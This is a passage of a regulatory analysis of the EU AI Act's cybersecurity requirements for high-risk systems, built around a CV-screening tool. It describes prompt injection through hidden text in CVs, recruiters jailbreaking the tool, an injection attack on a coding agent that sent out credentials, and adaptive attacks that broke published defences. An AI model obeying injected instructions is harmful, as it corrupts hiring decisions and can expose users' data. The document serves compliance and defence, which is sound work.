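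It is harder to tell whether Article 15(5) covers jailbreaks. A recruiter who tricks the tool into ranking candidates by age works for the deployer, so the recruiter is an authorised user and arguably not a third party. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks belong with cybersecurity, because they exploit a weakness to get past safety limits. But Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it depends on who the attacker is as well as on what the attack does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reads the requirement broadly, so that a system must keep working as intended when either users or third parties try to get round its safeguards. One could argue in its defence that the employer authorised the recruiter to use the tool but not to override its settings. The recruiter's act would then be unauthorised, but the recruiter would still arguably not be a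 third party.

The 2026 amendment gives some support to the narrow reading. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to a recital, those safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. The legislators therefore explicitly addressed users who defeat safeguards, but left Article 15(5) unchanged. The inference is modest, since they were amending a different provision for a different purpose.

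Other articles reduce the practical gap. Under Article 9, the provider must assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes a recruiter trying to get round the age setting. Under Article 26(1), the employer must take measures to ensure that its staff follow the tool's instructions.

### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering accidental errors, and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate interference. Suppose a security researcher applies for a job and lists a talk whose title quotes a well-known injection. The tool follows the quoted instruction and returns 96. This is the same failure as with the hidden sentence, but nobody attacked the tool, so on this reading it is a robustness problem.

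This division is hard to reconcile with the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 regulation on EU security certificates, which defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm systems or people, intended or not. Yet under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15. Nolte and colleagues trace the division to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which moved resistance to attack from robustness to cybersecurity. The EU's expert guidelines of 2019 and the Commission's white paper of 2020 had both treated it as part of robustness.

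The conflict may do little harm. Every provider of a high-risk system has to meet both paragraphs, and a certificate counts only as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. A certificate that also dealt with accidents would prove more than the provider needed. In 2026 the legislators listed "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as separate risks in a recital of the amending regulation.

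A difference in the required level could matter more. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for attacks is slightly lower. They suggest this is because a provider largely controls its own errors but not what attackers do.

The wording could support the opposite conclusion, because "as resilient as possible" excuses failure once a provider has done all it can, while "resilient" alone does not. Neither reading should change much in practice, because Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of both robustness and cybersecurity. It would also be odd to expect more of the recruitment tool when a researcher's CV confuses it by chance than when an applicant tries to confuse it.

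### Models, systems and the people who run them

Since Article 15 applies to the whole system, not only its model, Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately, including every model, and then combine the results. They base this on the last sentence of Article 15(5), which refers to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model.

This method could miss a vulnerability to prompt injection. The recruitment tool's text extractor might pass its test by reading every word in the file, and the language model might pass its own by following instructions, but the vulnerability appears only when the provider connects them. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components and defences can depend on one another, so an assessment along their lines would also need to test the assembled tool.

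Applying the duty to the system also helps a provider that cannot retrain its model. The provider can comply by changing what surrounds the model, for example by filtering the text or requiring a recruiter to check suspicious scores. If the duty applied only to the model, the provider would depend on the company that licensed the model to it.

"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's error, but the attacks listed beside the term in Article 15(5) work on models that function as designed. Nolte and colleagues propose that the term should cover any flaw that lets somebody exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This is nearly circular, but a reading limited to coding errors is worse because it would make the term redundant. The opening sentence of Article 15(5) already covers those errors as system vulnerabilities.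 On the wider reading, a language model's inability to separate instructions from data is a model flaw, so the list covers prompt injection without naming it.

Article 15(5) also leaves out organisational measures, such as staff training and rules on who may change a system, and mentions only technical solutions. Article 15(4) requires both kinds of measures against errors, and the GDPR and NIS2 require both for security. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures against attacks anyway, perhaps because cybersecurity already includes them. Recital 76 suggests that they must, since it refers to "suitable measures, such as security controls" without limiting them to technical ones.

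Article 26(1) fills part of the gap by requiring deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the recruitment tool's instructions require recruiters to open every flagged CV before rejecting or interviewing anyone, the employer must organise the work so that they do. If the instructions don't mention hidden text, Article 26(1) doesn't require the employer to do anything about it. The provider therefore largely decides how much security work its customers have to do.

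### How much risk may remain

Articles 8 and 9 help to determine what level of security is "appropriate". Under Article 8, the provider takes account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 9, the provider identifies known and foreseeable risks and adopts measures against them, in a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain, but the provider must check that it is acceptable.

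No provider could meet a duty to resist every attack. Nolte and colleagues explain that nobody can anticipate every type of attack and that attackers adapt to each new defence. Attackers also exploit a recruitment model's sensitivity to CVs, which it needs in order to work, so a rule that demanded complete resistance would in effect ban such tools. Legislators explicitly banned the practices in Article 5 but chose to regulate recruitment tools.

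Deciding what counts as acceptable is harder, and the provider makes the first judgement. As an invented example, suppose 15 of the 300 applicants for each job hide an instruction, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%, so an employer that fills 1,000 jobs a year would have about 260 corrupted rankings. The provider could truthfully report that its tool resists 98% of attacks, but an applicant who lost an interview might not find the remaining 2% acceptable.

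The 2% attack success rate will not stay constant either, because applicants can copy a phrase that worked for somebody else, whereas wear in one lift cable does not spread to others. If such a phrase spread online, the rate could rise sharply within days, and a risk that the provider had reasonably accepted would no longer be acceptable. Because risk management under Article 9 is continuous, the provider would have to reassess the risk and probably change the tool.

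Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Prompt injection should count as such a risk even when the weakness lies in a licensed model, because the provider can still filter the text, restrict what a manipulated score can do and warn employers about the risk.

### A minimum list of risks

The list in Article 15(5) is incomplete, so it matters how far Article 9 covers what the list omits. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to identify every AI-specific risk that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems address. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements and removed 24 that placed no obligation of their own on a provider or deployer, such as permissions and tasks for the Commission. Four raters then sorted the remaining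 87.

| Type of requirement | Articles 9 to 15 | Article 9 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses an AI-specific risk | 27 (31%) | 0 | 6 |
| Requires a process | 40 (46%) | 18 | 1 |
| Requires documentation | 20 (23%) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 18 | 8 |

Schnitzer and colleagues drew 40 distinct sources of risk from the raters' notes. Five come from the last sentence of Article 15(5): data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial input, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of model flaws. Prompt injection does not appear by name. The closest entry to a jailbreak is "unwanted misuse", which they trace to Article 13, on transparency, rather than to the security requirement.

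Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the 31% to the legislators' decision to let providers identify the risks of their own systems, rather than to neglect of AI-specific risks. For that reason, none of the 18 requirements in Article 9 specifies an AI risk, and the 40 sources are a minimum. A provider that defended its tool against the five listed attacks but ignored prompt injection would violate Article 9, since security specialists have known about prompt injection for years.

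The exact counts should be read with some caution. All four raters worked at the same institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering or research, not law. They agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks, where their score of 0.61 (1 means perfect agreement) only just met the study's threshold for "substantial" agreement. Three of the 40 sources come from Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment has since moved to a new Article 4a. The amendment does not affect the figures for Article 15.

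### Why the list fits AI agents poorly

An AI agent can take a series of actions towards a goal, often with access to email, files or other software. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 15 is broad enough to cover many attacks on agents, but argue that its list of threats is "not well-suited" to them. The list concerns tampering with data, models or inputs at particular moments, but an attacker who controls an agent can do harm through many steps that each look innocent. In one of their examples, a hijacked agent that gives financial or health advice might keep giving mostly useful answers while it gradually steers a user's decisions.

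They also describe a demonstrated attack on Google's Antigravity, a coding agent. Hidden instructions on a website led the agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out. As in the recruitment example, the attack entered through text that the model was supposed to read, but here the agent could act on it.

The recruitment tool could develop the same problem if its provider added functions that email candidates, book interviews and keep notes on earlier applications. An instruction hidden in one CV might then enter the notes and affect how the tool treats later applicants. The provider could miss this effect if it tested each CV separately.

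The Act's wording addresses part of the criticism. The opening sentence of Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's "use", which describes a hijacked agent fairly well, and Article 9 extends to foreseeable misuse. So agents that count as high-risk are not exempt. But their providers lack guidance, because the named threats give them little idea of what to test.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a stronger point about deployers, who often decide which tools and permissions an agent gets. If an employer lets the recruitment agent read its whole mailbox, any hidden instruction can do more damage. Yet deployers' main duty in relation to misuse is to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 does not require them to anticipate new kinds of attack.

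### No guidelines on Article 15 yet

Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by December 2026. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only the classification of systems as high-risk. The general part of that draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026), refers to future guidelines on complying with the requirements. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, also report that compliance guidance will follow, and note that even the classification draft came out more than three months after its original due date of 2 February.

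The 2026 amendment gives a deadline of 1 August 2027 for one set of guidelines, on how makers of Annex I products can combine the AI Act with other product laws. The recruitment tool falls under Annex III, so those guidelines will not address its provider. For Annex III systems, a recital says only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time".

Benchmarks may not clarify what Article 15(5) requires either. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The last phrase could cover cybersecurity, but the legislators did not mention it. For now, the provider has to decide for itself what Article 15(5) requires it to do about hidden text in a CV, and it has until December 2027 to build a tool that meets that interpretation.

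## How a provider shows that a system complies

Before selling the recruitment tool, the provider has to show that the tool meets Article 15, but nobody outside the company has to check. Some AI systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need one, according to a recital of the 2026 amendment. For recruitment tools, the AI Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation and signs an EU declaration of conformity.

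The provider can support its declaration in four ways. For the recruitment tool, the four differ mainly in what an authority must assume if it inspects the tool later.

| Route | What it can cover | Available in December 2026? | Who checks before sale | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The parts of Article 15 that the standard addresses | No, the cybersecurity standard is a draft | The provider | Presumption of conformity for those parts |
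| CRA compliance | Cybersecurity under Article 15, for products under the CRA | Not fully; the CRA's main duties start in December 2027 | Usually the provider | The system is "deemed to comply" |
| Cybersecurity Act certificate | The parts of the cybersecurity requirement that the certificate addresses | There appears to be no scheme for AI | A certification body, or the provider at the lowest level | Presumption of conformity for those parts |
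| The provider's own reasoned file | All of Article 15 | Yes | The provider | None |

Missing standards matter more for some products under Annex I, because certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The only AI Act standard available so far covers quality management under Article 17. Unless standards for Articles 8 to 15 are available before August 2028, these manufacturers will need a notified body.

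### The draft standard on attacks

The draft standard prEN 18282 will support Article 15(5). In the May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the provider describes the system and its surroundings, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result, in that order.

The draft groups its measures by the five kinds of attack in Article 15(5) and, within each kind, by the article's five verbs. It also defines some of these verbs, which the Act does not. It defines "control" as limiting or containing an attack's consequences over time. Scoring each CV separately would therefore count as control, because an injection in one CV could not then lower other applicants' scores.

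Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, but the draft defines two kinds. The applicant's hidden sentence fits the "indirect" kind, in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes, such as a document. This definition is useful because a whole added sentence is hardly the "small perturbation" by which the draft defines an adversarial example. The definition of "direct" prompt injection does not require the attacker to be an outsider, so it could include a recruiter who jailbreaks the tool. But a standard cannot extend the Act, and it remains doubtful whether Article 15(5) covers authorised users.

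The draft seems to help less with preventing prompt injection than with defining it. Its clause on threats to generative AI is about a page long and isn't divided by verb, whereas data poisoning gets more than two pages, with a heading for each verb. A provider could also look for suitable measures in the parts on adversarial attacks or model flaws.

The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. The provider would need other standards or its own arguments to address ordinary weaknesses, such as a keyword counter that hidden repetitions can fool, and the security of the server that stores the model.

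### Processes rather than thresholds

The draft is meant to give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and it includes a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. That clause shares one page with two other testing topics and the start of the next chapter. Because the standard has to cover recruitment tools, medical devices and lifts, a clause this short is more likely to require providers to set their own pass marks than to specify any.

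The draft's general principles also favour process. According to CEN-CENELEC, no provider can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and some techniques are less mature or less available for certain types of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

Suppose one recruitment tool lets through 2% of injection attempts and a competitor's lets through 10%. If both providers identified the risk, tested for it and recorded why they accepted the result, both might claim to have followed the standard. An applicant would reasonably want to know why the law treats the two tools alike.

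A fixed limit on the attack success rate would also have problems, because the rate depends on which attacks the tester tries. A limit of 2% means little unless the standard also specifies the attacks. If it did, providers could train their tools against those attacks while applicants moved on to new ones. A better compromise would be to require providers to publish their pass mark and the attacks they tested, which would at least let employers compare tools.

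### Delays and votes

In April 2025, the month of the first missed deadline, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. The standards still had to pass two votes, as European standards normally do. National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft in the Enquiry, then decide on the revised text in the Formal Vote. In October 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC allowed key AI standards to skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry was positive. It also asked for small drafting groups of experts already active in the work, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board had already postponed new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request.

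Skipping a standard's Formal Vote saves time, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that drafters will then deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version. If national bodies asked for more on prompt injection, for example, the first edition might appear without it. CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

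The Enquiry on prEN 18282 began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date of 27 August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026). Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July. In October the European Parliament still counted the standard among those in development, and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the vote by December 2026.

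After the standard is published, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal. This can take months, as it did for EN 18286, the quality management standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed EN 18286 as published in July. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The cybersecurity standard could go through the same steps and still be ready before December 2027, but a provider that has to redesign its tool needs to know the standard's content well before then.

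If standards bodies miss their deadlines, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" under Article 41, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It does not appear to have used this power for Article 15. Writing its own specifications would give the Commission direct control over the timetable, but it would lose some of the standards committees' technical expertise and might not finish any sooner.

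The openness of the process is also disputed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make standard-setting for AI more transparent. The request is reasonable, since the people who draft prEN 18282 help decide how much manipulation job applicants must put up with. Their decisions have legal consequences even though no parliament votes on the text.

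### The missing robustness standard

Article 15(4), on errors and accidents, needs a standard of its own. CEN-CENELEC originally planned a standard, prEN 18229-2, that covered both accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as a set of "high-level horizontal requirements" (requirements for all sectors) with a method for adapting them to particular uses. The description does not mention numerical limits.

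The plan has since changed. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed three parts of the framework, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the transparency part now had the number "prEN 18229-2". In August, DIN began a project for a fourth part, on accuracy alone. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part as not specific to any sector and does not mention robustness. CEN and CENELEC may have moved robustness to another document, but no title on Portail Qualité's list mentions it.

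The provider of the recruitment tool may therefore get a standard that covers the applicant who hides an instruction before it gets one that covers the security researcher who quotes an injection in a CV without meaning to attack the tool. In the meantime, it could use ISO/IEC 24029, the published international series on the robustness of neural networks, but doing so would not give it a presumption of conformity.

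### What has changed since 2023

Two EU bodies looked for gaps in existing standards in 2023, before legislators had agreed on the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* that AI is largely software, so general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 already help if there is guidance on applying them to AI. It found that existing standards did not adequately cover where data and AI components come from or how to measure robustness. It also called for shared terminology and for standards on the skills and tools of those who assess AI systems.

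In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre advised providers to start with a security risk assessment of the whole system and to combine established security practices with controls specific to AI. It warned that some AI models could not yet be made secure enough on their own, so a high-risk system built on them might comply only if other parts of the system made up for the weakness.

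| Gap in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared terms for attacks on AI | Nearly closed; prEN 18282 defines the main attacks but is still a draft |
| Guidance on applying general security standards to AI | Partly closed, for instance by the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which has no citation under the AI Act |
| Origin and traceability of data and components | Open at EU level; a standard on datasets is in development |
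| Measures of robustness | Open |
| Skills and tools of assessors | Partly closed; ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of AI management systems, and an EU framework is in development |
| Models that nobody can fully secure | Open |

Standards bodies could close most of these gaps with more work, but closing the last one depends on research. prEN 18282 acknowledges the limit in its principles and leaves the provider to decide when a model is too weak for recruitment.

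### General or context-specific standards

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, argues that standards written for all sectors cannot give a provider enough guidance. Robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system has to withstand and where people use it. A recruitment tool should give the same score when an applicant changes the font, and a lift's door sensor should still detect a person in poor light, but neither test is useful for the other system. According to the paper, the suitable tests depend mainly on the use case, the data and the model.

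Under the paper's proposal, general standards would still supply common principles and terms, while standards for particular domains would identify the risks and suitable methods. Providers could also add new methods and lessons to a shared repository that changes faster than a formal standard. A repository suits prompt injection particularly well, because successful attack phrases can spread within days, whereas prEN 18282 has already taken years.

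There is also a good case for general standards. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission argues that technology-neutral, performance-based standards let companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones, compete on equal terms. A company that sells both a recruitment tool and a tool for assessing students could follow one security standard instead of two. General standards also cover products that nobody foresaw. According to Portail Qualité, CEN-CENELEC's AI committee already had 35 standards in development in July 2026, so writing a separate one for every use in Annex III would probably take many more years.

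The context-specific approach to attacks is probably most defensible if it keeps the process in prEN 18282 the same for every system and varies only the list of tests by sector. A list for recruitment could include tests for instructions in white text, tiny print, a file's metadata or another language. The list could be an annex or a technical report, which standards bodies can revise more easily than the standard itself.

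Legislators have moved slightly in this direction, but only for products. The amended Article 40(2) tells the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. A medical device manufacturer may therefore get guidance for its sector. The article does not require anything similar for recruitment, education or credit scoring.

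### When CRA compliance is enough

The second route is for systems that are also products under the CRA, such as an installed version of the recruitment tool. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment added, a high-risk system that falls under the CRA is "deemed to comply" with Article 15 as far as cybersecurity is concerned, provided it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA.

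Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a high-risk AI system is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets three conditions. The product must meet the CRA's security requirements, the manufacturer's procedures must meet the CRA's requirements for handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. An amendment later repeated this rule in the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council explain that they did this to make the rule more visible, and that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

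The third condition matters most, because some of the CRA's own requirements fit attacks on machine learning better than others. The table gives one interpretation of how well they fit.

| Attack | Closest CRA requirement | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Protect the integrity of stored and processed data | Partial; training usually happens before there is a product to protect |
| Model poisoning | Exercise due diligence over third-party components | Fairly good, though an ordinary component check may miss a backdoor |
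| Evasion | Ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity | Weak; the altered input arrives exactly as its sender wrote it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Protect the confidentiality of data | Partial; the attacker sees only answers that any user could get |
| Prompt injection | Protect commands and data from unauthorised manipulation | Arguable; the hidden sentence adds a command but leaves the operator's own intact |

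The CRA requires products to come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", but it applies this requirement on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, which allows a less absolute reading. Read literally, the requirement would keep almost every installed product with a language model off the market, because specialists have known for years that language models follow injected instructions. The CRA also expects manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities through security updates, and an update can fix a text extractor far more easily than it can stop a model from following injected instructions.

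Under a recital of the CRA, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Together with the third condition, this recital extends the CRA route to poisoning and evasion. The provider must still demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires, so meeting ordinary software requirements is not enough. The route mainly saves the provider a duplicate assessment.

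Some providers may treat the third condition as a formality. A declaration of conformity is short, and a sentence in it claiming compliance with Article 15 proves very little. An authority that doubted the claim would have to examine the risk assessment and test results behind it. If these did not cover hidden text in CVs, the authority could argue that the provider had not met the condition and that the system was therefore never "deemed" to comply.

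A provider that complies with the CRA must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, because Article 12 of the CRA does not affect them. The AI Act's conformity assessment procedure normally applies, so the provider of an installed recruitment tool would again assess its own compliance. For some products that the CRA lists as important or critical, the CRA's own procedures apply instead for cybersecurity.

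Standards for the CRA are only slightly further ahead. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and more than 30 others are in preparation. It sets out generic principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its support. Others will cover specific types of product, such as browsers, routers and password managers. The announcement does not mention attacks on AI models, so this first standard probably won't answer the provider's question about hidden text.

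### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

The third route is the certificate that Article 42(2) of the AI Act accepts as proof of cybersecurity. It must come from a Cybersecurity Act scheme whose reference appears in the Official Journal. ENISA prepares each scheme at the Commission's request, and the Commission then adopts it. Schemes can offer three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high). They can allow manufacturers to do their own assessments only at the basic level.

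As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a certification scheme for AI systems. Its first scheme, EUCC, covers hardware and software products and uses the Common Criteria, an international method in which a manufacturer lists its security claims and an accredited laboratory tests them. The provider of the recruitment tool could in principle obtain an EUCC certificate for its access controls. The certificate would not help with the hidden sentence unless the claims also covered prompt injection and the laboratory had a sound way to test them.

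In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, ENISA would normally have twelve months to prepare a certification scheme, and organisations could obtain certificates for their overall security as well as for products and services. A faster procedure would be welcome, since EUCC took more than four years from request to adoption. But speed is only part of the difficulty with AI, because the Commission would first have to request a scheme for AI systems, and ENISA would then have to work out how to decide that a system resists attacks well enough, which is also the problem in drafting prEN 18282.

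A certificate for the provider's whole organisation would be less useful here. It could show that the company trains its staff and controls access to its servers, but Article 15 concerns the system the company sells. A company that does both could still sell a recruitment tool that follows instructions hidden in white text.

If a certification scheme for AI did appear, someone other than the provider would test the recruitment tool at the higher levels of assurance. The standard does not offer this, and internal control never requires it. Certification bodies would probably charge a small company a good deal, and a certificate could become outdated as soon as applicants found a new attack. Certification therefore makes more sense for tools that many employers use than for one that a single company builds for itself.

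### The provider's own technical file

Every provider of a high-risk system has to compile technical documentation, whichever route it takes. Where a standard or certificate covers a requirement, the provider can refer to it in the documentation. Until one exists for Article 15, the provider has to show in full how the system meets that article. Annex IV requires a description of the cybersecurity measures, signed and dated test reports and, where the provider has not applied harmonised standards, a detailed account of the solutions it chose instead.

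In a good file for the recruitment tool, the provider would explain how text gets from a CV to the model, who could tamper with it on the way and what the provider did about each possibility. The provider would also report how often test injections still changed a score, and why it considers that rate acceptable for job applicants. The assurance argument that Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose would suit this because the provider has to answer objections to its own claims.

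The provider can use the structure of prEN 18282 for its file, even though the draft gives no presumption of conformity. An authority would probably accept the draft as some evidence of the state of the art, particularly if the final standard is similar. The provider should be careful about relying on details, because CEN-CENELEC warns that the text may change without notice.

Under the amended Article 11, small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce and notified bodies must accept. The form will save work on routine descriptions, but providers still have to demonstrate compliance, and a short answer about cybersecurity is risky while there is no standard to cite.

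This route leaves the provider in a weak position when something goes wrong. Suppose a rejected applicant complains in 2028 that other candidates manipulated the ranking. Without a cited standard that covers prompt injection, the provider has to persuade the authority that its measures were appropriate. It is unlikely to succeed if its file contains only a claim that the model "resists manipulation" and no test of hidden text.

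## Testing a system against attack, and what the results prove

The provider of the recruitment tool needs test results for its technical file, and an authority that later reviews the file needs to know how far it can trust them. A sound test has five steps: the tester states what the attacker knows and controls, chooses the attacks, lets the attacker adapt to the defence, measures how often the attacks succeed, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A shortcut at any step can make the tool appear more secure than it is.

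### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker with "white-box" access has the model's parameters, while one with "black-box" access can only send inputs and read the answers, sometimes with the probability the model gives to each. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to describe tests of language models. It assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power at every level, because the tests are meant to show whether a defence works rather than how much computing power it takes to break.

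A job applicant usually has much less access. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. It assumes that an applicant controls everything in the PDF but cannot observe or query the employer's system. That is realistic for one person applying for one job, but it underestimates other attackers. A CV-writing service could get access to an employer's account, try hundreds of phrases and sell the ones that work. The provider should test its tool against both kinds of attacker.

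### Choosing the attacks

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from 2019 to 2025 and found hidden text aimed at screening software in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of these cases, the text listed skills or experience and contained no instructions. A provider that tests its system only against instructions, such as the hidden instruction to give the highest score, would therefore miss most of the hidden text that applicants use.

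Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured how much the success rate depends on the attack used. They took 150 pairs of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles and had language models rate each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added one of four kinds of attack in one of four places in the profile, and counted the attack as successful if the rating improved. The table gives the success rates for three of the models without any defence, averaged over the four places.

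| Model | Direct instruction | Invented experience | Hidden keywords | False changes to the job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B version) | 29.9% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5% | 46.2% | 22.5% | 81.2% |

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to tools built on current models. The differences between the columns are more useful, because they show that a provider using Llama 3.1 could truthfully report a success rate of 9% or 49%, depending on which attack it tried.

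### Letting the attacker adapt

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can study the defence and change their approach. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and adapted their attacks to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

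Nasr and colleagues used three automated methods and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The automated methods repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and used the most promising to write the next batch. The attack success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12 defences. For three defences against prompt injection, they give results for both kinds of test on the same benchmark.

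| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

One defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. The automated search beat it 76% of the time without information about its design and 95% of the time with that information. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

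These attackers had advantages that a job applicant lacks. When the team tested filters, for example, the automated attack could see how confident the filter was. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the figures cannot be used to pick the best of the 12. But a jump from about 1% to over 95% on one benchmark is too large for such details to explain, so a near-zero result on a public list of attacks is very weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that a determined attempt to break it failed.

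*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a defence for CV-screening tools that strips hidden text, redacts suspicious phrases and places the CV between markers that tell the model to treat it as data. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, every attack succeeded against the undefended tool and none succeeded against the defended one. However, Barach used a simulated model that could obey only text outside the markers, so the simulation largely guaranteed the defence's success. The markers resemble Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues broke on a real model. Stripping hidden text is still sensible, but providers should test it with the model they use.

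### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right while under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right when it is not under attack.

Suppose experts have agreed which of 1,000 old applications deserved an interview, and the recruitment tool gets 900 right. The tester then adds an attack to every application, and the tool gets only 810 right. Its clean accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 81%, and the attack succeeded in 90 of the 900 cases where there was a correct decision to overturn, or 10%. If no attack corrects a mistake by accident, the three figures are related by

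robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which here is 0.90 × 0.90.

Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary and on altered data, and that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. Ranking tools by this gap can also put a bad tool ahead of a better one. A tool that falls from 60% to 58% accuracy under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 81%, but an employer should still prefer the second because it is more accurate even under attack.

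The provider has even more choice in how to define a successful attack. If it tests 300 altered CVs, twelve might score higher, six of them by more than ten points, and two might enter the top twenty that the recruiter reads. The provider could then report a success rate of 4%, 2% or 0.7%. The last figure best reflects the harm to other applicants, but it depends on how strong the competition was for the jobs in the test. Language models can also give different scores to the same CV, so the tester should score the unaltered version several times to see how much the result varies by chance.

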